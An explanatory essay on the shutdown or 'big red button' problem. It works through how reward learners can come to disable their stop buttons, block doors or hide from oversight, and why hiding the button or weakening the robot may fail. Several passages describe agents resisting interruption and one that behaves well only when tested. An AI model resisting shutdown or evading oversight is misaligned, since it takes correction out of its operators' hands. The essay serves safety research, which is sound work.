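# Would a Robot That Learns from Reward Disable Its Own Stop Button?

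## What is the argument, and where does it come from?

The big red button problem in AI safety concerns machines that learn from reward. A person who supervises a robot can usually halt it or take over its controls with a button, a remote control or a software command. If the robot learns by trial and error to collect reward, and collects less whenever a person halts it, it may learn to favour actions that keep the person from halting it. Researchers use "big red button", "kill switch" and "off switch" to mean a stop button in the broad sense of any device a person uses to interrupt the robot.

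Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, illustrates the problem on his project page *Big Red Button* with a robot that earns 10 points for each block it stacks. When a child steps in, the operator freezes the robot to keep the child safe, and the robot earns fewer points. If a run is long enough to stack thirty blocks and the freeze takes up the time needed for ten, the robot finishes with 200 points instead of 300. The operator did the right thing, but the robot is scored only on blocks. If it had jammed the button earlier in the run, it would have finished with nearly 300 points, and nobody could have stopped it when the child came near.

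### How a machine learns from reward

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error which actions lead to more reward. Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, describe it in the standard way, as a Markov decision process. At each step the robot is in some *state*, which for the block-stacker would include the positions of its arm, the blocks and whatever else its sensors register. The robot takes an *action*, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the old state and the action. The robot also receives a *reward*, a number set by a rule its designers wrote. A *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each state, and the aim of learning is to find a policy with a high *return*, the total reward over a run.

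Designers often make later rewards count for less. They multiply a reward *k* steps ahead by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, 10 points received ten steps from now count as about 3.5. A robot that discounts heavily has less to gain from a detour to disable its stop button, because the detour loses points immediately and the benefit comes only later.

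A robot that always took the action it currently rated best would never find a better one. Designers therefore make it *explore*, most simply by having it take a random action a small fraction of the time.

Riedl and Harrison use a method called Q-learning. It keeps a table with one number, $Q(s,a)$, for each pair of a state *s* and an action *a*. The number estimates the discounted return from taking that action in that state and acting as well as possible afterwards. After every step the method corrects one entry:

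$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\left(r_{t+1} + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1},a') - Q(s_t,a_t)\right)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at time *t*, $a_t$ is the robot's action, and $r_{t+1}$ and $s_{t+1}$ are the reward and state that followed. The "max" term is the highest entry among all the actions $a'$ available in the new state. The learning rate $\alpha$, a number above 0 and at most 1, sets how far one experience moves the entry. The bracket is the difference between the value estimated from this step and the value already in the table.

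An example with invented numbers shows how an interruption changes the table. Suppose the entry for reaching toward the next block is 50, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. The robot stacks the block, receives 10 points and arrives in a state whose best entry is 60. The step was worth 10 + 0.9 × 60 = 64, which is 14 more than predicted, so the entry rises to 51.4. If the operator instead freezes the robot in mid-reach, it receives no points and ends up in a state whose best entry is 40. The step was then worth 0.9 × 40 = 36, so the entry falls to 48.6.

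The formula doesn't refer to a button, an operator or a shutdown, and the robot doesn't need to fear being switched off or even have a concept of it. The interruption shows up only as a lower number, which later updates carry back to the states that came before it. If another chain of actions disables the button and so leads to states where those low numbers no longer occur, the entries along that chain will end up higher.

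The difference between on-policy and off-policy learning matters a good deal for the stop button. An on-policy learner, such as Sarsa, learns the value of the behaviour it actually carries out, including whatever an operator forces on it. Q-learning is off-policy, which means it learns the value of the best behaviour regardless of what it carried out.

### From DeepMind and Oxford to Georgia Tech

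Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2014 raised the worry that a hypothetical superintelligent agent might resist shutdown, because being turned off would lower its expected reward. In 2016, Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute applied this worry to ordinary reinforcement learning in *Safely Interruptible Agents*. They assume that the designers have written a correct reward function, and ask how to keep human interventions during learning from teaching the robot something undesirable even then.

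Their example is a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or go outside and carry boxes in for a reward of 1. Carrying has the bigger reward because it is more important. But it rains half the time, and when it rains a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Ignoring the walk outside, carrying boxes earns 0.5 on average, which is less than sorting earns, so the robot learns to stay indoors, which nobody intended.

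This robot drifts away from the place where people interrupt it and never touches a button. To do this, it needs no understanding of people or switches and no special skill with its hands. Orseau and Armstrong treat disabling the button as a further outcome of the same bias. Orseau explained why in an email to Business Insider, quoted in an article that the World Economic Forum republished as *What if robots decide they want to take control?* (2016). He wrote that if an agent expects a reward but can predict a shutdown, "it will try to resist so as to get its reward". Most of the dispute about Riedl's argument is over the large step from drifting away to resisting.

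Orseau and Armstrong wanted a learner that would learn neither to avoid interruptions nor to seek them, a property they called *safe interruptibility*. They proved that some learners have this property under certain assumptions and that others need only a small change to gain it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, with which Armstrong was also affiliated, presented the result as part of a wider goal called corrigibility, meaning that an agent helps its operators correct or replace it instead of resisting them.

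Press reports simplified the paper. Business Insider's headline was "Google has developed a 'big red button'", but the paper takes the button for granted and studies how a learner comes to treat it. Motherboard told its readers that a safely interruptible AI "can always be shut down, no matter what". No theorem in the paper implies this, because even a robot that is perfectly indifferent to its button may have a broken one. Newsweek's headline presented the button as saving the world. Orseau himself was calmer. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *How to stop robots from taking over?* (2016), he told the BBC that "the state of our knowledge doesn't require us to be worried", though he thought it important to start work on safety before any problem arose.

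Riedl took up the problem soon afterwards. His project page has a demonstration in a small simulated world, and his 2017 paper with Brent Harrison of the University of Kentucky reports fuller experiments in the same world, in which a Q-learning agent learned to disable its button. As a remedy, Riedl and Harrison propose switching the interrupted robot's sensors and motors to a simulation so that it never registers a loss.

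### What Riedl claims

Riedl and Harrison write that if a system has "sufficient sensor and effector capability" and learns by reinforcement while it works, it is "theoretically possible" that it will discover that the kill switch deprives it of long-term reward, and so learn to disable the switch or keep the operator from using it. Effectors are the parts a robot uses to act on the world, such as arms, grippers and wheels.

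In their account, the robot learns to block the button through exploration. It occasionally takes random actions, and the operator sometimes has to stop it. In one trial, it happens to do something that blocks access to the button. Because nobody can interrupt it, that trial lasts longer and earns more reward, so the robot may then prefer sequences of actions that block the button. It never sets out to defeat the operator. In a June 2017 interview with Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute for the podcast *Creative AI with Mark Riedl & Scientists Support a Nuclear Ban*, Riedl said such actions might include locking the control room door, building a wall, pinning a person down, or even harming someone.

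Riedl told Conn that no one will ever build a robot that never needs stopping. The paper gives the reasons: the designers may specify the wrong objective, the learned policy may be poor, sensors and motors make errors, and a robot that is still learning tries things out. These are all ordinary engineering failures, so the case for a stop button does not depend on any view about superintelligence.

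Riedl also says that designers could keep the robot from seeing the button, or build it so that it physically cannot interfere when someone presses it. But he argues that a robot with "sophisticated machine vision" and a general ability to manipulate objects would get around both of these simple precautions. His prediction depends on this point, which ties the danger to abilities that robot makers are already trying to improve.

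He calls the problem speculative on the project page, and writes that the robots of the time could not sense or do enough for it to arise. He described it to Conn as a matter of "looking further into the future", and he and Harrison write that for the immediate future one can make autonomous systems safe by keeping them away from people.

In an early criticism, *The “big red button” is too late* (2018), Arnold and Scheutz question the argument's importance but don't dispute it. They grant for the sake of discussion that the proposed remedies work, but object that somebody still has to notice a robot misbehaving before pressing the button, and by then the harm may have happened. They would rather test the robot's decisions continually in simulation and keep the button as a back-up. That seems right as advice about priorities, but the button can't serve as a back-up if the robot has learned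 to disable it, so Riedl's question still matters.

### The five conditions

Spelled out, the argument needs five things to be true of the same robot:

1. Being stopped costs the robot reward.
2. The robot can perceive what bears on being stopped, such as the button, the operator or the door between them.
3. It can act on what it perceives, well enough to keep someone from using the button.
4. Its learning discovers that doing so leads to more reward.
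5. The policy that comes out of the training then does it.

If being stopped doesn't reduce the robot's reward, it has no reason to disable the button. In one of Riedl and Harrison's experiments, nobody pressed the button during training, and the agent did its task and left the button alone. The reward lost to interruptions must also be greater than the reward lost while disabling the button. If a robot loses one block's worth of points a week to interruptions, and disabling the button takes as long as stacking five blocks, it gains points only if the benefit lasts more than five weeks.

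The robot needs both perception and the ability to act. A security camera may see the operator, the button and the cable between them but have no way to affect them. A powerful industrial arm may be able to crush the button but have no sensor that distinguishes it from the table. The perception can be indirect, however. Riedl and Harrison point out that an agent can find out that locking a door makes its trials longer without being aware of the button at all.

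Discovering the benefit of disabling the button is harder than the story of the lucky random action suggests, because the extra reward arrives only after the robot has reached the button, disabled it, gone back to work and kept working past the moment when the operator would have stopped it. A robot that explores at random must hit on that whole sequence by chance, probably more than once. A robot with a world model, a learned predictor of what actions will lead to, might find the sequence by planning, without ever having tried it. Either way, the robot needs some experience or knowledge of interruptions while it is still learning, so it can't learn from interruptions that begin only after its training has ended.

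The argument also assumes that the robot then does what its learning found rewarding. This is nearly obvious for a Q-learner, whose learned policy is to pick the highest entry in its table. It is less obvious for a large neural network, because training with reward may produce habits that earned reward in training without any general tendency to seek more of it elsewhere, least of all by a route as unusual as sabotage.

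The argument can therefore fail at any of the five conditions, and it is less likely that all five hold than that any one of them does. If each condition held with a probability of 0.8, independently of the rest, all five would hold about one time in three. They are not independent, because a robot that sees and handles objects well will also find more ways to interfere with a button while it explores. But Riedl's forecast concerns sight and manipulation, and robots can improve enormously at both without meeting the other conditions, which depend on how the designers score an interruption, how the robot learns, and whether it is still learning when people begin to stop it.

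## How does a simple learner come to disable its button?

Riedl and Harrison built a very small grid world in which all five conditions can hold. The agent starts at position (1,1) and can move up, down, left or right. A blue cell stands for the place where it does its job, such as stacking boxes. The agent gets 10 points for every step it spends there and loses 1 point for every step it spends elsewhere. Reaching the blue cell doesn't end the run, so without interruptions the best plan is to go straight there and stay.

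A red cell holds the stop button. A simulated person moves every five steps along a counter-clockwise route that passes over this cell. When the person touches the button, the agent loses control, and the remote control moves it away from the blue cell in a random direction. The agent regains control after the person leaves the red cell, and then has to find its own way back. If the agent takes the "disable" action on the red cell, the button permanently stops working and the person can no longer interrupt the agent.

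Riedl and Harrison trained the agent by Q-learning for 10,000 trials of 1,000 steps each. In one version nobody presses the button, in another the person starts pressing it only after training, and in a third the person presses it throughout training. The table gives the total reward that Riedl and Harrison report for a trial and the step counts that follow from it.

| When the person presses the button | Total reward | Steps in the blue cell | Steps elsewhere |
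|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 9,967 | 997 | 3 |
| Only after training | 5,655 | 605 | 395 |
| During training | 9,945 | 995 | 5 |

An agent that spends *n* of its 1,000 steps in the blue cell scores 10*n* − (1,000 − *n*), which gives the counts in the last two columns. Each step elsewhere lowers the score by 11 points, because the agent loses 1 point and misses the 10 it could have earned.

The agent that nobody interrupts spends three steps outside the blue cell. The agent that was interrupted during training first goes to the button and disables it, which takes two more steps and loses 22 points. The agent that was interrupted only after training never disables the button. The person presses it 50 times, and the agent spends 392 extra steps away from its task and loses 4,312 points. Each press uses up about 7.8 steps, or 86 points, including the walk back. Disabling the button therefore saves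 4,290 points in this world, on a task that earns just under 10,000.

### Why the timing of the interruptions matters

The last two agents in the table have the same body, the same task and the same person walking past the button. They differ only in what they had experienced before their learning stopped.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that the discount factor is 0.99 and the run never ends. Staying in the blue cell forever is then worth 10/(1 − 0.99) = 1,000. Leaving for two steps and then staying in the blue cell forever is worth −1 − 0.99 + 0.9801 × 1,000, or about 978. An agent that trains without interruptions will sometimes wander onto the red cell and try the disable action, but it can learn from this only that it wasted some steps. Its table of values therefore ends up with lower entries for disabling the button than for going to work.

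The person starts pressing the button after training, when those entries no longer change. Each press leaves the agent in a cell it learned about in training, so it follows the highest entry there back to the blue cell. It loses thousands of points without learning from the loss.

If the person presses the button during training, the agent's table reflects the reward lost to interruptions. At the rate of pressing in the experiment, an agent that allows the interruptions averages 5.655 points a step, so going to work with a live button is worth only about 566. Disabling the button first is still worth about 978, so the agent disables it. An agent trained without presses leaves the button alone because its table doesn't include these losses, even though disabling the button would earn more reward once the presses begin. If it had kept learning after they began, it would have had the same reason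 to disable the button, although how long it would take to learn this is a separate question.

A learner of this kind also needs to perceive some difference between a working button and a disabled one. If the state recorded only the agent's position, taking the disable action on the red cell would lose one point and lead back to the same state, with the same best entry, so walking off to work would always look better. The agent would earn more after disabling the button, but the extra reward would go into the entries for the blue cell, and nothing would connect it to the disable action. A method that credits every action in a run with the run's total reward doesn't have this limitation.

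### When disabling pays

A short rule captures the trade-off between the detour and the interruptions. Let *d* be the number of extra steps that disabling the button takes, *n* the number of interruptions it prevents, and *m* the number of working steps lost to each. If every lost step costs the same and the agent doesn't discount, disabling pays when

$$d < n \times m$$

In the grid world, *d* is 2 and *n* × *m* is 392, so disabling the button is much better. Even a single press in a whole trial would be enough to justify it, since each press loses the robot 7.8 steps. If the person pressed the button only once every three trials on average, disabling it would still be slightly better. The size of the reward doesn't affect the choice. If the designers gave 1,000 points a step in the blue cell instead of 10, the detour and the interruptions would each lose the robot 100 times as many points,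 and the best plan would be the same.

Designers could try subtracting points for disabling the button. To deter this in a trial with 50 presses, the penalty would have to be more than 4,290 points, and longer trials with more presses would need a larger one. Such a penalty is easy to set in a world with a single disable action. In *The shutdown problem*, a decision theory paper, Thornley (2024) doubts that it would work for a capable agent. Training the agent not to block one person's way to the button might leave it willing to build a decoy button, make threats or get another agent to do the blocking. Its aversion to interfering with the button might also be strong enough for every situation it met in training but too weak once it found an unusually valuable opportunity. These objections concern agents far more capable than a Q-learner in a grid, but they also apply to Riedl's robot, whose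 general ability to manipulate objects would give it many ways to keep someone from a button.

Another set of grid worlds provides a check on the rule. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) trained agents to collect coins before a run ended. In their main example, the run ends after four steps, but stepping on a "shutdown-delay button" adds four more. The best coin an agent can reach is worth 2 without the extra steps and 3 with them. Agents given an ordinary reward for collecting coins learned to step on the button almost every time.

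In a grid where the agent could reach the best coin only by letting the run end early, the same kind of agent left the button alone and took the coin. It also left the button alone in a grid with just one coin, which it could collect either way. So these agents delayed the end of the run only when doing so increased their reward. The result is less clear in another grid, where the agents walked around some walls for a coin worth 1 and passed up a coin worth 2 that required using the button. They may not have learned the task fully, or this may have been the choice that maximized their reward, since with a discount factor of 0.9, seven extra steps would more than halve a coin's value.

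Thornley and colleagues used REINFORCE, a method that makes whole courses of action more likely when they have earned more reward, so the effect doesn't depend on Q-learning's update rule. However, their worlds have no operator. The run ends on a timer, so an agent that delays the end isn't working against anyone. They trained these agents mainly to compare them with others whose reward they had changed to make them neutral about how long a run lasts.

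### Stops that are still far off

Discounting makes the detour less attractive, and how much less depends on how far off the stop is.

Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 can make a two-step detour now to avoid a single stop lasting 20 steps. The stop begins *t* steps from now. Measured in lost working steps, the detour costs 1 + 0.99 = 1.99. The stop costs

$$0.99^t \times (1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots + 0.99^{19}) \approx 18.2 \times 0.99^t$$

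The second number is larger than the first only if *t* is at most about 220. If each step takes a second, the agent has a reason to disable the button now only if the stop is less than four minutes away. With a discount factor of 0.9 the limit falls to 14 steps, and with 0.999 it rises to about 2,290. Later stops barely change the limit. If a 20-step stop recurs at even intervals forever, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 should make the detour when the interval is shorter than about 230 steps.

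Discounting is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because the calculation assumes that the agent must disable the button now or never. If the agent can still reach the button later, it does better to keep working and make the detour shortly before the stop. An agent that ignores its button when the stop is 300 steps away may head for it when the stop is 50 steps away. Discounting protects the operator when the stop is hard to predict, or when the chance to disable the button comes early and then passes.

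Making the agent less patient also makes it less useful. Thornley proves that, under some standard conditions on an agent's preferences, the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to affect whether someone presses its button later. His example is an agent whose goal is to discover facts. To be of much use, it should be willing to give up 50 facts in the first period to discover 101 in the second. But an agent that patient will also give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown before the second period, if that lets it discover the 101. The theorem describes the choices of an agent that has already been trained and has consistent preferences, so it doesn't show that training will produce such an agent.

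### Fetching the coffee

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the best-known version of this reasoning. In 2019 Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in a short *Scientific American* article that intelligence doesn't by itself produce a drive to dominate. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the public exchange that followed.

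Russell describes a Markov decision process in which a robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person in this world has some chance, "however small", of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Russell writes that the robot will necessarily press that button as part of the best solution, without needing hatred or a survival instinct. He calls this "a simple mathematical observation".

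Let the coffee be worth 1 and let *p* be the probability that the person switches the robot off before it delivers. If the robot leaves the person alone, its expected reward is 1 − *p*. If it presses the button, it gets 1. Pressing is therefore better for any *p* above zero, provided that it doesn't reduce the reward. If pressing takes one step and the robot discounts at 0.99, the delayed coffee is worth 0.99, so pressing is better only if *p* is more than 1 percent. The same rule applies in the grid world, and Russell's version assumes that disabling doesn't reduce the reward.

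Zador asked who had decided that switching off the person was the best solution, since attacking people is risky for any robot that isn't omnipotent, and they might retaliate. Russell answered that it is the best solution in the decision process as he defined it. He was right, but so was Zador, because that definition leaves out a risk that a real robot would face. To include it, suppose that an attack on the person fails with probability *q*, and that the robot is then certain to be switched off. Attacking is better only when *q* is smaller than *p*. A clumsy robot that is unlikely to be shut down would therefore do better to just fetch the coffee. A more capable robot has a smaller *q*, which gives some force to Riedl's prediction about capable robots. LeCun replied mainly that designers would build safeguards into the objective, but that is a claim about how people will make robots and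 doesn't change the calculation.

In an earlier magazine interview, which LeCun quoted in the exchange, Russell had said that a machine with "any goal whatsoever" has a reason to preserve its own existence. This is a stronger claim than the toy example supports. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may have several goals, and that some of them, such as respect for what people want, may conflict with staying on. Showing that survival helps with one goal doesn't show that it helps with all of them taken together. This objection matters little for a block-stacking robot, because its reward depends only on blocks. It matters more for a system rewarded in training for following instructions as well as for finishing the job.

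### Learners that seek the button

Being stopped doesn't always reduce a robot's reward. Suppose that a robot loses 1 point for each step it spends away from its goal, as in Riedl and Harrison's grid, but that pressing the button ends the run and fixes the score. With 110 steps left and the goal 105 steps away, the robot would lose 105 points on the way and earn 50 at the goal, for a total of −55. If it stopped at once, it would get 0, so it would do better to press the button itself. In Riedl and Harrison's grid, it would gain nothing by pressing the button, because the clock keeps running during an interruption and the robot keeps losing points.

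In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) analyse what death means for AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent that no computer could run, and for a related agent that knows from the start how its world works. They define death as the point after which an agent observes nothing and takes no actions. They show that, for an agent that maximises expected reward, death is equivalent to entering a state where it receives a reward of 0 forever.

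If rewards are never negative, the agent that knows its world avoids certain death whenever some available action leads to a total above zero, because death is worth zero. If all rewards are negative, every way of carrying on is worth less than zero, and the agent chooses death whenever it can. Designers could therefore turn one kind of agent into the other by subtracting 1 from every reward. An agent that expects ten more steps at 0.6 points each compares 6 with 0 and stays alive. After the subtraction, it compares −4 with 0 and chooses death if it can. The subtraction changes the agent's choice because death is still worth zero. If death were impossible, every course of action would lose the same amount, and the best behaviour would not change.

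Martin and colleagues also found that AIXI becomes more confident that its world is safe each time it survives a danger. Only its own death could correct this belief, and after that it can't learn anything. Similarly, a robot that people switch off for good can't learn from the loss, because it has no later experience. Riedl and Harrison's agent can learn about its button because it comes back after each interruption, 50 times in a trial, and has to walk back to work.

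An agent's motive to disable its button therefore depends on whether carrying on is worth more to it than being off. Thornley states this as a theorem. The agent can leave its button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one, and these actions change only how likely the press is. Under conditions that include consistent preferences and no concern about tampering as such, an agent that prefers the button unpressed will try to prevent the press, and one that prefers it pressed will try to cause it. A reward for being stopped that exactly matched the value of carrying on would remove the motive to do either, but that value changes as the work proceeds, so a fixed reward is unlikely to keep matching it.

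Some researchers would deliberately build agents that seek their own stop button. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, suggests making shutdown the primary goal and useful work the secondary one. He would enclose the system in a deliberately weak barrier, with an off switch just outside it, and put a much stronger barrier around both. A system too weak to reach the switch would do the useful work instead, while one that became dangerously capable would get through the first barrier and turn itself off.

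This removes the usual motive for sabotage but creates others. Thornley and colleagues warn that such a system might behave badly on purpose to make people shut it down, or do serious harm so that nobody could turn it back on. Conitzer adds that it might delay its shutdown while it rearranged the world to be sure of succeeding, and that people might respond to each shutdown by strengthening the inner barrier and switching the system back on, which would defeat the purpose.

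Even a reward meant to lead to shutdown can keep a learner running. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an agent whose designers want it to shut down. Steps towards shutdown are useful to the agent, but if it mistakenly learns to treat them as rewarding in themselves, it can do better by continuing to take them than by shutting down.

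## Is it enough to hide the button or keep the robot weak?

Riedl's project page describes tests of two simple precautions in his grid world. The "unaware" agent's observations leave out the button, and the "helpless" agent has no way to disable it. Neither learns to prevent the interruptions. The unaware agent earns about 7,327 points in a trial and the helpless one about 5,743. With the rewards and 1,000-step trials of the 2017 paper, those totals correspond to 757 and 613 steps in the blue cell, compared with 997 for an uninterrupted agent.

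The precautions themselves probably didn't cause the gap between the two scores, since neither agent prevents an interruption. The remote control moves an agent in a random direction, and it may have carried the helpless one further from its work. Each agent would still gain many working steps from a disabled button, 240 per trial for the unaware agent and 384 for the helpless one. Both precautions leave that motive in place and rely on the robot never finding a way to act on it.

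### Why the unaware agent doesn't learn

An agent that stays in the blue cell normally gets 10 points, but if the person presses the button at that moment, the remote control carries the agent off and it gets −1. An agent that can't observe the button can't tell these two moments apart, so it sometimes gets 10 and sometimes −1 for what looks like the same action in the same situation. It also can't tell a working button from a disabled one, so its single entry for working in the blue cell settles near the average of these rewards.

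An example with invented numbers shows how far this distorts the value of the disable action. At a discount factor of 0.99, as before, working is worth about 566 if the button is live and 1,000 if it is disabled. If random exploration disables the button early in one of every ten training trials, the shared entry settles at about 609. From the red cell, walking to work is worth about 595. The disable action leads back to the same apparent state, so its entry is −1 + 0.99 × 595, or about 588. Disabling the button therefore seems to lose 7 points, although it actually gains about 400.

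Researchers call this problem *perceptual aliasing* or *hidden state*. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate it with a robot going from an office to a printer. The robot may come out in either of two places that both look like "hall" but require it to go in different directions. They add that Q-learning may never settle in such a world, and in some simple cases its entries oscillate.

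The trouble comes from an assumption in one-step learning. *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, 2024) explains that this kind of learning treats the current observation as if it contained everything relevant to the future. The learner in effect solves an averaged world, which blends the hidden situations in proportion to how often it meets them. In the averaged version of Riedl's world, the disable action has no effect.

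### Learners that score whole runs

Hiding the button works less well against a method that compares the total rewards of whole runs. In *Evolutionary Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning*, Moriarty, Schultz and Grefenstette (1999) built a small problem with two places that both look blue to the learner. Going left gives a reward of 3 in one and a negative reward in the other, for an average of −0.5, while going right averages 1. A Q-learner settled on going right in every run, and its policy has an average total reward of 1.0.

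They also tried an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of policies and breeds new ones from those with the highest total reward. About 80 percent of the population converged on a policy that earns 1.875. This policy goes left at blue, and avoids blue when it starts from the side where going left would bring the loss. A policy only needs a higher total reward than the others to spread, so this one spread without ever distinguishing the two blue places.

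Many methods lie between these extremes. According to *Learning What to Memorize* (2021), a version of Sarsa that passes credit back over many steps at once has been useful in practice when observations are incomplete, even without memory.

A whole-run learner that observed only its position in Riedl's world could still get stuck. If it always disabled the button on the red cell, it would stay there forever, because the cell looks the same afterwards. Choosing its actions partly at random would let it leave. In the printer example, any fixed rule takes forever on average, but Kaelbling and colleagues calculate that a robot does best by going east about 60 percent of the time and west otherwise. An agent that took the disable action nine times out of ten on the red cell, and otherwise walked on, would waste about nine steps there and leave behind a disabled button in 90 percent of trials.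 With 392 working steps at stake in each trial, it would save about 353 on average. Riedl and Harrison trained only Q-learners, so these savings are calculated rather than observed in an experiment.

A similar experiment has been done, though, with a hidden supervisor instead of a hidden button. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) let an agent choose between doing a task in simulation and doing it for real. In simulation, the agent got a reward of 0 for doing the task properly and 1 for exploiting a flaw in the reward function. For the real task, the rewards were 2 and 3. Whenever the agent chose the real task, a supervisor ran its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor forced the agent to abort the real task, with a reward of −3.

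Although the agent never observed the supervisor, a method that used only the total reward of each policy learned in all 100 training runs to behave properly in the simulation but, outside it, exploit the flaw. Langlois and Everitt note that such methods are relatively rare, because ignoring the structure of the world makes learning much harder.

### Cameras and memory

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes Riedl's answer to the hidden button: "The robot will learn about the button because it will see it." A camera image can show a person standing at the button, a broken button casing, or a shut control room door. Trials that looked alike to an agent unaware of the button now look different, and the Q-learner has separate entries for them. Disabling the button then takes the agent from a situation worth about 550 to one worth about 980, and the Q-learner credits the increase to the disable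 action.

Even if designers removed the button from the image, the robot could still see someone walking towards the button, because it has to see people to avoid running into them. Better perception makes the robot safer in ordinary use, but it also gives the robot more information about when someone is likely to stop it.

An image doesn't always show whether a button works, however. If the robot has cut a cable behind a panel, the button looks the same as before, but the robot can tell the difference if it remembers cutting the cable. Kaelbling and colleagues write that an agent must use its memory of earlier actions and observations to behave really effectively in a wide range of environments. In an example from Allen and colleagues, an agent walks down a corridor and sees only the colour of the square it is on. The colour of the first square determines which way it should turn at the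 end. Without memory, the agent turns the right way half the time, but it can always turn the right way if it remembers that one colour.

The agent on the red cell would likewise need to remember only whether it has already taken the disable action, and it wouldn't have to see the button. So removing the button from a robot's observations doesn't hide it if the robot remembers what it has done.

Allen and colleagues also found a way for a learner to detect that its observations are incomplete. It makes two estimates of the same value, one built up step by step and one that relies more on the rewards of whole runs. The estimates agree if the observations contain everything relevant, and almost always disagree if something is missing. The learner then trains its memory to reduce the disagreement. On a set of difficult tasks, this often did significantly better than ordinary training with memory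 and never did worse. They developed the method to improve performance, not to study stop buttons. But the information the unaware agent is missing is the state of the button, so the method would push it towards remembering what the designers had left out.

Memory doesn't always help a robot tell situations apart. *A Study of State Aliasing in Structured Prediction with RNNs* (2019) trained networks with memory on a task where two situations had the same best action but different rewards. Some networks failed to distinguish the two and never found the best policy. This happened mainly when training adjusted the policy directly, and much less when the network had to estimate values, because it had to distinguish the situations to get both values right. Working with a live button and working with a dead one could form such a pair, because the best action in both is to keep working.

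Information about the button can also leak in during training. Many reinforcement learners have an *actor*, which chooses the actions, and a *critic*, which estimates how good they are and is used only in training. When training in simulation, designers often give the critic the full state of the simulated world and the actor only what the robot's sensors will provide. Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025), in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, prove for a simple class of learners that a fully informed critic removes the error terms that arise when different states look the same to the learner. If the full state includes the button, the critic will rate disabling it highly, and the actor may learn to do so without ever observing the button. Designers who want to hide the button therefore have to hide it from the critic too.

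### Locking a door without knowing why

Riedl and Harrison argue that a robot can learn to lock a door without being aware of any button, which is a stronger point than the one about cameras. The unaware agent seems at first to contradict them, since it never learned to disable a button it couldn't observe.

The two cases differ because disabling the button changes nothing that the unaware agent observes, while a robot can observe a locked door. Suppose a robot has no camera and senses only its position and whether the door is locked, and the person can reach the button only through that door. The robot's table has one entry for working with the door open, worth about 566, and another for working with the door locked, worth 1,000. If locking the door takes two steps, locking it before working is worth about 978. A plain Q-learner will learn to lock the door first, even though neither the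 button nor the person appears in its table.

The risk from a Q-learner depends on whether anything it observes or remembers differs between the times when people can stop it and the times when they can't. A door sensor, a clock or a record of its own actions may be enough, so vision is not the decisive step that Riedl's prediction makes it. Vision still matters because it adds thousands of such details at once. A robot with three sensors might be safe because its designers have worked out that none of them carries this information, but designers can't check every detail in a video stream.

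### Taking away the means

In the grid world, "disable" is a single action, so a designer can delete it. A robot arm has no single "disable" action because it receives commands for its joints and gripper, and the commands that stack crates on a pallet will also stack them against a door. Forbidding particular ways of blocking the button has the same problem as penalising them, since the robot could use almost any object in the room to block it another way.

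Each prohibition achieves little because the robot loses far more steps to interruptions than it would spend preventing them. If designers rule out the two-step detour to the button, and the next easiest method is to drag crates in front of a door for 100 steps, the helpless agent would still gain by dragging the crates, because it loses 384 steps a trial to interruptions. Designers would have to rule out every method that takes fewer than 384 steps. Reducing the number of steps lost to interruptions is more effective. If a trial contained a single eight-step interruption, the robot would lose reward by spending more than eight steps to prevent it.

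Keeping a robot weak rules out some ways of preventing a shutdown, such as building a barricade out of crates or pinning a person down. But it also limits what the robot can be used for, and some methods need hardly any strength. A robot vacuum cleaner may be able to push a door shut even though it can't smash a button.

### Stops out of sight and reach

A robot's stop control does not have to be a button in the same room. An operator can send a stop signal by radio, or designers can put the switch where the robot can neither see nor reach it. The robot then cannot tamper with the switch directly, however skilled it is at manipulating objects.

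A radio stop button still needs a receiver, usually on the robot, and a signal that reaches it. If a steel wall blocks the signal, the button can't stop the robot behind the wall, so the robot loses less reward there. The robot only needs to observe its position to learn this, so even a simple Q-learner could come to prefer working behind the wall, as Orseau and Armstrong's warehouse robot came to prefer staying indoors. Riedl and Harrison's remedy, which works inside the robot, also assumes that the robot can neither observe nor modify the circuits and code involved. They write that there are no safety guarantees if it can.

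An operator must also notice that something is wrong before sending a stop. Langlois and Everitt list hiding from oversight, along with disabling an off switch, as ways an agent can avoid interventions. A robot that happens to do its riskier work behind a shelf will be stopped less often, wherever the switch is. The remote stop is safest when it works everywhere and the operator can always see the robot, because then nothing the robot does changes how likely it is to be stopped. Hardwired emergency stops are an attempt to meet the first condition.

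### Seeing a button and singling it out

Even a button in plain view is only one detail among many, and a trained policy may ignore it. The best evidence comes from *vision-language-action models*, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) describes work that found objects' attributes and positions encoded in the inner layers of one such model, but the robot may not act on that information.

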